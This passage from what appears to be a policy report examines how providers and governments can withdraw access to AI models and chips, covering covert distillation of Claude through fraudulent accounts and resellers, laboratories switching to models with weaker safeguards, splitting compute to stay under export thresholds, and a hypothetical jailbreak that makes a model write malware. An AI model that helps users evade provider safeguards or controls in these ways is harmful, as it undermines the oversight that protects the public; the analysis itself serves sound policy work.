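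These files are small given how much work goes into them. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 140 gigabytes of weights, which the firm could download in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A full checkpoint, from which training can resume, is several times larger but would still take only hours.

If the provider froze the firm's storage before the firm had downloaded anything, the firm would lose all its work. If the firm had downloaded a checkpoint every three days, it would lose at most three days' work. The provider could demand that the firm delete its copies but would have no way to check that it had.

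An API customer keeps every answer it has saved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of animal venom toxins and a program for optimising them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered paralysing toxins. Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions, but the researcher presumably still has the atlas and the program. Another user, working through a reseller, took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and few providers could investigate an account that quickly.

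An attacker who has used a model to find a software vulnerability still knows about it after the provider closes the account, and only a fix to the software removes the danger.

### Training a model on another model's answers

The most valuable thing a user keeps after losing API access may be training data. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar ones. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that this requires no knowledge of the teacher's design and works with standard tools for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples).

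AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. They object when competitors distill those models covertly and against their terms of service. The distilled model is a new model and may be much weaker than the original, but its developer holds the weights, so the original model's provider can't switch it off.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a small student model can learn this way from three commercial teacher models. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, whose weights are published. It was tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, which is harder.

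| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The gain on GSM8K is very large, but on MATH the worked solutions added only one to five percentage points over plain answers. The untuned model scored so close to zero that it may not have been answering in the expected format, so part of the gain may have come from learning that format. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation improved most student models, but on some tasks it left at least one worse than before.

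Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and using software tools, from fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories have collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even if the exchanges contained little about them. Anthropic gave no figures for either finding and has a commercial interest in making distillation look harmful.

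Its claim that safeguards don't carry over to the student has some independent support. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports an "alignment collapse" after a student was distilled from harmless exchanges alone. This is plausible, since harmless exchanges would contain few refusals for a student to learn from.

### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling American models to "free-ride" on their capabilities. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had started raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, about a year earlier. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood says that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

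Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers:

| Laboratory | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
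|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models, and used Claude to build its internal systems for developing AI.

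The periods in the table show when Anthropic counted exchanges, which may differ from how long a campaign ran before anyone noticed it. Anthropic seems to have detected MiniMax's campaign fastest, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax still had time to collect millions of exchanges. Three US agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024 or earlier, more than a year before Anthropic's first public accusation, although OpenAI's private warnings show that American companies knew of the problem before then.

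The agencies were the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. In a joint advisory of September 2026, they named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' AI development. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on sale in August 2025 or later, months after the original R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek could have used them only for later updates, after mid-2025.

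China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). When news of Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba broke in June, Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused three months later.

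In its reply, the ministry defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Several American companies have reported the same behaviour on their own systems, so Chinese laboratories probably did collect answers on a large scale. It is far less certain how much this improved their models, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure improvement.

Anthropic responded by banning accounts, blocking suspicious requests and sharing information with other companies. It also made Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, so that saved answers would be less useful for training. This should help somewhat, since *The Distillation Game* found that models trained on summaries still learned something, but less than models trained on full reasoning.

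The US agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. A distiller might then train on poor data for weeks without noticing, which could do more damage than a ban. But an innocent customer under suspicion might also train on the altered answers unknowingly, and would have the same trouble as the researchers affected by Fable 5's covert limit.

### How banned users come back

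When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second group. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek in February, but DeepSeek had 12.1 million exchanges in July, about 80 times the number in the accusation. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the bans didn't keep DeepSeek out.

Many of these laboratories reached Claude through resellers, which hold large numbers of accounts and pass customers' requests through them. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Banning a reseller's accounts cuts off all the customers using them until the reseller opens new ones.

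*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the resellers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some models aren't officially available. In an ordinary Beijing office building with about 30 tenants, one occupant told a reporter that six of the tenants sold access to Claude and similar services (The Information, *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

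Access through a reseller is often worse than official access. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. They tested three of the others closely, and 46% of the 24 connections they checked failed a test of whether the connection reached the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API but about 37% through these resellers.

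Newer services look somewhat better. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and found that nine gave answers measurably different from the official ones for at least one model. Ten of the 20 charged less than the official price, including seven of those nine. The sample included only services with English interfaces that accepted cards or PayPal, so it may not represent resellers in China. A banned user who buys from a reseller may therefore regain access to a model, but can't be sure it is the one they lost.

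Claude's answers can also reach an organisation through other people's accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Banning a laboratory's own accounts would not stop such purchases. MiniMax allegedly set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. One of those customers was working with data from an agency under Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic was thus serving people it would have refused as direct customers.

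A user can also switch to another model or provider. Zhipu first tried to distill Fable 5's hacking abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to a leading model from another American company, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share sale gives a rough idea of how much use rule-breakers get before anyone stops them. It attributes about 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year to customers Anthropic later found to have broken its policies or commercial terms. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a short history of Claude account bans, puts this at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers violations of every kind and leaves out customers Anthropic hasn't caught.

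In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one in ten of those appealed. The number of accounts in Alibaba's first group was less than 0.05% of the number banned, so a large total of bans is weak evidence that the most determined users have gone.

### What identity checks change

A check that relies only on a phone number is cheap to defeat. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote a study of the market for fake online accounts, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post, which put the typical price of a throwaway number at under 30 US cents. In the University of Cambridge's index of these prices, the average for the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo-ID rules.

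At those prices, the phone checks for a network of 20,000 accounts would cost about $5,200 in the United States and $99,000 in Japan. The stricter rules make the checks 19 times as expensive, which would hurt a small reseller, but a company that trains large AI models could easily afford either amount.

Anthropic can now demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. This is harder to pass than a phone check, but results so far are mixed. After Anthropic updated its rules on location and ownership in November 2026, some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Chinese passports, while others could still use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges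 in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported rapid growth in the resale market. Nobody seems to have published measurements of that market from before and after stricter checks.

Even a perfect identity check shows only who holds an account. If the holder passes on requests from 50 other people, the provider still has to detect that from the account's activity.

### A 90-day project on each layer

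The formula from the first section, 1 − (d + c)/T, allows a direct comparison. Suppose the firm plans a forbidden 90-day training run on rented chips, the same run on chips it owns, or a 90-day campaign to collect answers from an API. Once someone detects the project, suppose the cloud provider needs a day to stop it and the API provider an hour. Nobody can reach the owned chips. The share of intended use denied is then:

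| Detection | Rented chips | Owned chips | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 66% | 0% | 67% |
| Day 80 | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| After completion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row makes renting and APIs look much easier to control than ownership. By the second row, most of that advantage has gone.

The table also assumes that the user stays out. Suppose it returns after g days and works at a fraction r of its old speed until the original deadline. The share denied falls to

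(g + (1 − r) × (T − d − c − g))/T

If the API provider bans the firm on day 30 and the firm resumes two days later at 80% of its former speed, the ban denies it about 15% of its intended use, compared with 67% if it never resumed. If the firm can also extend its deadline, the ban only delays its work.

Returning is harder for a firm that needs 1,000 accelerators. It would have to find another provider with enough free chips, pass its customer checks and move its data. If this took 14 days, the firm would lose 16% of its intended use by day 90, or it could finish two weeks late. It would also have to start its work again unless it had saved a checkpoint where the first provider couldn't block access, so freezing the storage could set it back more than stopping the chips.

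The same is true late in the run. A cut-off after detection on day 80 scores only 10%, but the firm would lose the whole model if it had no outside copy. With an outside copy, it would keep a checkpoint from a run that was 90% complete. The remaining work would take nine days on 1,000 accelerators, or 90 days on 100. The firm might also use the checkpoint as it was, though it would probably be somewhat worse than the finished model, particularly if the firm had saved its best training data for the end. After completion, the firm could run the finished model with any other provider.

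Alibaba's API campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day if its 151 million exchanges were spread over all of May, June and July. At that rate, it would have matched the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February in just over two hours. By day 30 it would have collected 49 million, about three times as many as Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories in February. The next 100 million would probably improve a student model less than the first 49 million did, so a ban on day 30 that denies 67% of the exchanges may deny much less than 67% of the benefit.

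Access still has value after the first few weeks because teacher models improve. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A laboratory that loses access keeps the answers it has already collected, but it can't learn from the next model unless it regains access. It also needs accelerators to train a student model on the answers, so chip controls and API bans can reinforce each other.

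Late detection is therefore more useful against a user with long-term plans than against one with a single project. If a cloud provider discovers the forbidden run just after it ends on day 90, it can't stop that model from being trained. But if the firm planned to rent the chips for 3.9 years, the time a typical design stays in frontier training, the provider can still deny it about 94% of the intended use, provided no other cloud company takes it on. A firm that owned its chips could start a second run the next day.

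## How do export licences and sanctions reach computing that has already been sold?

Export licences apply to shipments, and a cloud provider that rents out a chip doesn't ship anything. Until November 2026, this left a large gap in US controls. If the hypothetical firm that wants 1,000 accelerators had its headquarters in Shanghai, sellers would have needed a licence to supply it with H100s anywhere in the world, and BIS would probably have refused. But an independent data center in Malaysia could have bought the same chips without a licence and lawfully rented them to the firm.

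Many Chinese companies rented chips in this way. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented computing power comes from Southeast Asia.

### Is renting a chip an export?

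In January 2009, BIS published an advisory opinion (a written answer about how its rules apply) concluding that providing computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to US export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners use remotely, which is one reason lawyers questioned the Fable 5 order.

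A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to restricted technology even when nothing is shipped. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It was still pending in the Senate on November 12, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

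On November 16, before the Senate had acted, BIS filed a rule that avoids the question of whether renting is an export. The licence still applies to the chip, but whether the owner needs one now depends partly on who will rent the chip. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably but doesn't entirely overturn it.

This approach probably makes the rule easier to defend in court, but it also limits the rule to cases where someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A firm in Shanghai that rents from a data center in Virginia uses chips that have never left the United States, so the rule doesn't seem to apply. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

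### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Its central provision, a new § 744.24, is an end-use control, meaning that whether a supplier needs a licence depends on how the item will be used. A supplier needs a licence for advanced AI chips, wherever they are going, if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. BIS decides applications case by case.

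BIS's regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include awareness that something is highly probable. The agency can infer that awareness if someone deliberately ignored or avoided the facts. A seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will rent the chips, though one that asked and was told a convincing lie may not have broken the rule. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners, but the shell companies that Tan describes remain an obvious way around the rule.

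BIS measures a "significant" volume in total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that it introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For a single chip,

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of each number in bits

The second factor compensates for the fact that chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's published specifications give these equivalents, leaving out a feature called sparsity that raises the advertised speeds:

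| Chip | Peak trillion operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 13,500–15,000 at 4 bits, depending on the server | 54,000–60,000 | 200–222 |

At eight chips per server, 200 B300s fill only 25 servers. Garcia Herrero judges the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center. The hypothetical firm's 1,000 accelerators would exceed it by about a third if they were H100s. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold if they were B200s.

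The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long. A tenant with 750 H100s would stay below it and could do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations by running them for nine months at 40% of peak speed. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so this is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. The model would be useful, though far behind the strongest ones.

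The tenant could also divide its work among data centers. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one provider rented the firm 500 H100s in Singapore and 500 in Malaysia over such a network, the two sites together would exceed the threshold. If the firm rented 500 from each of two unrelated providers, the sites would be counted separately and stay within the threshold, unless the providers had linked them. Heim and colleagues compared this weakness to splitting a bank transaction.

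### Chips that are already installed

The control also covers chips already delivered. Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Japanese customers and now wants to rent them all to the firm. The chips would not move, but the change of use would count as an in-country transfer, so the operator would need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even for an owner who had no part in the original export.

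US export rules also still apply if an owner builds the chips into a foreign product. The rules normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption for goods containing these chips. A server assembled in Taiwan is therefore covered because of the chips inside it.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. But the exemption depends on how the chips are used, which an operator has trouble checking. A tenant could run recommendations on 1,000 H100s during the day and train a language model on them at night. Classifiers that detect AI training wouldn't be enough to identify the violation, because recommender systems need training too.

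The rule also requires sellers to get a licence for new shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Some chips already on their way got a 30-day grace period. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

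In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025, and with it a category of export control for AI model weights. BIS was tightening its control over rented chips while dropping a control over the weights that users can take away from them.

### Ninety days to get a licence

Many data centers were already serving Chinese customers when the rule came out. BIS gave them 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS's regulations allow it up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the deadline.

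BIS needs this threat because it can't switch off or recall the chips. But most operators expect to need more chips, and BIS can block those sales. It can therefore make an operator withdraw computing power from someone else by threatening to block future sales to that operator.

If the threat works, its effect depends on how long the customer planned to keep using the computing. A 100-day project that began on November 19 would be 90% complete by the deadline. A customer with six years left on one of the long leases common in Southeast Asia would lose about 96% of its remaining use. Either customer would also have nearly three months to download its weights and checkpoints, so BIS is giving up much of the benefit of surprise.

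An operator has a financial reason to comply if

p × F > R − S

where p is the chance that BIS detects continued service and cuts off supply, F is the profit the operator expects from future American chips, R is the income from its Chinese customers, and S is the income from whoever replaces them. Fines, loyalty and the cost of breaking contracts would complicate this, but the formula shows why two operators might respond very differently to the same threat.

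Recent rental prices can be used to estimate part of the formula. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives figures from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on November 24. An operator with 1,000 B300s in constant use would earn about $68 million a year at the old price and $63 million at the new one. If the lower price lasted four years, the operator would lose about $19 million in revenue. Taking two months to replace its Chinese customers would add about $10 million, for a total loss of nearly $30 million.

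Suppose the operator also hopes to buy another 1,000 chips and expects $80 million in profit from them over the same four years. It should then comply if it thinks the chance of losing its supply is above about 36%. But if nobody replaced the Chinese customers, complying would cost about $270 million over that period, more than three times the profit from the new chips, so even the certainty of losing its supply wouldn't make complying worthwhile.

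Some operators might gain from the change. B300s rented for $4.55 an hour a year earlier, so an operator that had locked in a price near that could earn 58% more by dropping its Chinese tenant and renting to someone else at $7.19. The new rule might give it a legal excuse to break that contract.

### When the threat works

The threat should work best on a growing operator with many possible customers. Early signs suggest that it is working. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told The Business Times that data center companies in Asia and the Pacific were trying to sell excess capacity to American buyers. Jain would not name any of them, and he has an interest in an active resale market. The 7% fall in price is consistent with his account, but it is weak evidence of the rule's effect because prices had already been falling in October.

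Lenders are adding to the pressure. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients recently tried to extend its loans, but its lenders delayed, citing due diligence. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) for data centers in the region since 2023, with at least 31% coming from Southeast Asian banks. A bank that expects a borrower to lose its tenants or its chip supply may demand changes well before BIS acts.

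The threat of losing access to new chips is much weaker against an operator that depends on Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China through its owners or tenants. Tenant data is not public, and the figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Bridge and DayOne together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An operator that bought or planned new chips mainly for ByteDance may have little reason to give up ByteDance to protect its supply.

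Refusing further licences also has little effect on operators that already have all the chips they want, or that never expected to get them legally. The same AsiaOne report describes a Chinese university with deep ties to the military that bought Nvidia H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. Refusing a licence would not stop such a buyer, because it is already buying without one.

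Operators can depend less on American supply by switching to Chinese chips, but for now this would be expensive. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese accelerators, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform about 55% to 75% below an H100. An operator would need about 2,200 to 4,000 of them to replace 1,000 H100s, along with the space and power to run them. If Chinese chips improve, operators will have less need for future American supply, and the threat to withhold it will weaken.

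The United States could also weaken the threat by using it too broadly. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had notified partners, including Dell and Super Micro, that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the new rule. A short pause while Nvidia works out how to comply would do little harm. But if operators that give up income by dropping their Chinese customers still can't get chips, other operators will have less reason to do the same.

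Diplomacy could also weaken the threat. A trade truce between the United States and China expires on January 10, more than five weeks before the deadline for existing data centers. Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on talks between the two countries, in which China can use its dominance of rare earths and other critical minerals as leverage. An operator that thinks Washington may give up the rule in a deal has good reason to apply for a licence and keep serving its customers in the meantime.

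### Doubts about earlier deployments

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule as "significant but contestable".

The answer determines how much BIS can do to an operator that ignores the deadline. If the operator bought its chips lawfully and started renting them out in 2025, BIS would find it hard to punish that conduct, because it was in line with BIS's own published opinions. BIS could still argue that continuing after November 2026 requires a licence. If the original sale was illegal, the operator is in much more trouble, because General Prohibition Ten would forbid it to knowingly keep running the chips.

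BIS already bans supplying advanced chips without a licence when they are "for" a Chinese company, and it could argue that this ban covers some chips that a Chinese company rents. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 chips only because a Chinese company had reserved all of them for seven years. BIS might say these chips were for the Chinese company from the start. The operator would reply that it owned the chips, that its customer was renting them, and that BIS had said since 2009 that renting was outside its rules. It could also cite the assurance BIS gave data center operators in its May 2026 guidance.

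The operator seems to have the better argument if it really controls the chips and chose its own customers, but its case is weaker if the Chinese company picked the equipment, paid for it in advance and ran the cluster. BIS threatened to restrict future supply rather than prosecute immediately, perhaps because it recognised that many existing projects fall between these two cases.

The rule could still change before the deadline. BIS made it effective before receiving public comments, which are due by January 19. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, so they can more easily stay below the threshold and, if necessary, cut those customers off.

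### What Chinese developers could lose

Moonshot, the Chinese developer that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If halving a developer's computing power doubles the time between its releases, overseas chips would supply about half of what Moonshot uses. This estimate is crude, but it fits with China's best-known developers relying on foreign data centers more than the national figure of 23% suggests.

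The company expects this from a complete cut-off, which the rule may not produce. Moonshot could use several unrelated providers and stay below the threshold at each, or one of its providers might get a licence.

Zhipu's experience is harder to attribute to chip controls. The company, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of the sources told The Business Times that it missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new limits on computing power could delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On November 23, Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets this model match others three or four times as large. If that is right, Zhipu has kept improving its smaller models even though scarce computing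 power has slowed its largest one.

Developers that can't rent chips may also try to buy them. AsiaOne reported that Chinese companies were rushing to reserve overseas capacity even before BIS announced the rule, and that traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips because they expected tougher enforcement. For governments that want to be able to withdraw access, this is a worse outcome, because nobody outside China can cut off a developer that moves from a rented cluster in Malaysia to smuggled servers in China, even if it has fewer chips there.

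### Selling H200s to China

In January 2026, ten months before it restricted rentals, BIS made it easier to get a licence to sell some of the same chips to China outright. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips below 21,000 TPP and under a limit on memory speed, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these chips. If the exporter meets several conditions, it now decides case by case.

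Some of these conditions are fairly easy to enforce because BIS can check them before the chips leave. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance, usually by testing a sample from each batch. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales won't delay American orders.

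The other conditions depend on what the buyer does later. It has to secure the building, screen its own cloud customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer breaks its promises after delivery, BIS can refuse further shipments but can't take back the chips it has already let through. This resembles the threat to data centres in the November rule, but BIS is much less able to find out what happens inside a building in China than inside one in Malaysia.

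The January rule is hard to defend as a way of keeping the power to withdraw access. BIS will consider letting a Shanghai firm own 1,000 H200s in China, but the rule kept the presumption of refusal for selling them to the firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Under the November rule, an independent data center in Singapore also needs a licence to rent 1,000 H200s to the firm. RAND's argument for renting rather than selling chips to China would support nearly the opposite arrangement. There are other reasons to prefer sales, such as earning money for American chip makers, and BIS may reject most applications anyway.

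### Sanctions on cloud services to Russia

Governments can also forbid their companies to provide a service, without relying on the chip underneath it. The European Union and the United States both did this to Russia, starting with ordinary business software:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | December 18, 2023 | June 12, 2024 |
| What companies may not supply | Software for managing companies or for industrial design | Cloud and support services for similar software, and IT consultancy |
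| To whom | Russia's government and organisations established in Russia | Anyone located in Russia |
| Time to stop | Until March 20, 2024, to end existing contracts | Until September 12, 2024 |
| Some of the exceptions | Subsidiaries of companies from the EU and allied countries, at first; humanitarian work, with permission | Subsidiaries of American companies; help with closing or selling a foreign company's Russian business |

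The US Treasury's sanctions office issued the American ban. In both cases, companies had about three months to stop, close to the 90 days in the November 2026 rule. A grace period gives legitimate customers time to move their data and providers time to work out who is covered, but other customers can use it to move their data too. Sanctions that freeze a named company's assets usually allow much less time, as in Nayara Energy's case.

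A ban on services gives a government more direct control over its own providers than the November rule gives BIS over a data center in Malaysia. An American cloud company that ignored the Treasury could face heavy fines or prosecution, even if it did not want to buy more chips. But a customer that has installed the software on its own computers may lose only updates and support.

The American ban of 2024 did not cover rented computing power in general, so it would not by itself have stopped a Russian company from renting accelerators to train a model. The EU added AI services and high-performance computing to its sanctions in October 2025. Neither ban directly binds a provider in a third country, such as the United Arab Emirates. However, the November 2026 rule includes Russia among its arms-embargoed countries, so that provider would now need a US licence to rent more than 758 H100s to a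 Russian company. If it refused to apply for one, BIS's main leverage would again be the provider's need for more chips.

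## Which AI safety duties depend on being able to withdraw access?

Most of the cut-offs so far were aimed at a particular user or country, but sometimes the problem is the model itself. A developer may test a model for months, release it, and then learn that it can do something dangerous or that its safeguards don't work. The developer's options then depend on where copies of the model are running.

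*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how developers can prepare to withdraw access to a model. It borrows from how companies respond to cyberattacks, with separate plans for preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. It recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, set up incident response teams, and agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. The proposal covers only models that people use through an interface such as an API, because a developer that has published the weights can't enforce most of these restrictions.

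A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists the main corrections: restricting particular users, limiting how often they can send requests, removing a capability or feature, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

### One fault in three settings

Suppose a developer releases a model for programmers. Thirty days later, a researcher finds a way to word requests so that the model writes malware capable of disabling a hospital's computers. The hypothetical firm with 1,000 accelerators is one of the developer's customers.

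A developer that runs the model on its own servers can use every correction on the list. It can add a classifier that blocks the dangerous requests, search its records for people who have already made them, and take the model offline if the classifier doesn't work.

The firm might instead run a copy of the weights on machines it rents from a cloud provider, perhaps to keep its data in its own account. The developer then sees none of the firm's requests and can't cut off its access to the model. The cloud provider can stop the machines, but it may not know which of its customers are running this model.

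If a firm runs a model's weights on its own chips, nobody else can shut the model down. The developer can still offer a repaired version, end the firm's licence, and sue.

| Correction | Developer's servers | Customer's cloud account | Customer's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a user | Developer can refuse the next request | Cloud provider can suspend the account | Only the customer can |
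| Limit requests | Developer can | Only the customer can | Only the customer can |
| Remove a capability | Developer can, for everyone at once | Customer must install the fix | Customer must install the fix |
| Forbid a use | Developer can check and enforce | Contract, with little means of checking | Licence terms and lawsuits |
| Shut the model down | Developer can | Cloud provider can stop the machines, but not copies elsewhere | Only the customer can |

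A fix that customers must install themselves helps honest customers most. If 1,000 customers hold copies of a model and 95% of them install the fix within a week, 50 vulnerable copies remain, and anyone who wants the model to write malware is probably using one of those. A customer with the weights can also undo many fixes by training the model further. Off-switches in the chips could stop the remaining 50 copies, but they would also stop all other work on those chips.

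### "Recall" and "withdrawal" in EU law

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) distinguishes two remedies, withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". A recall aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service, or disable it.

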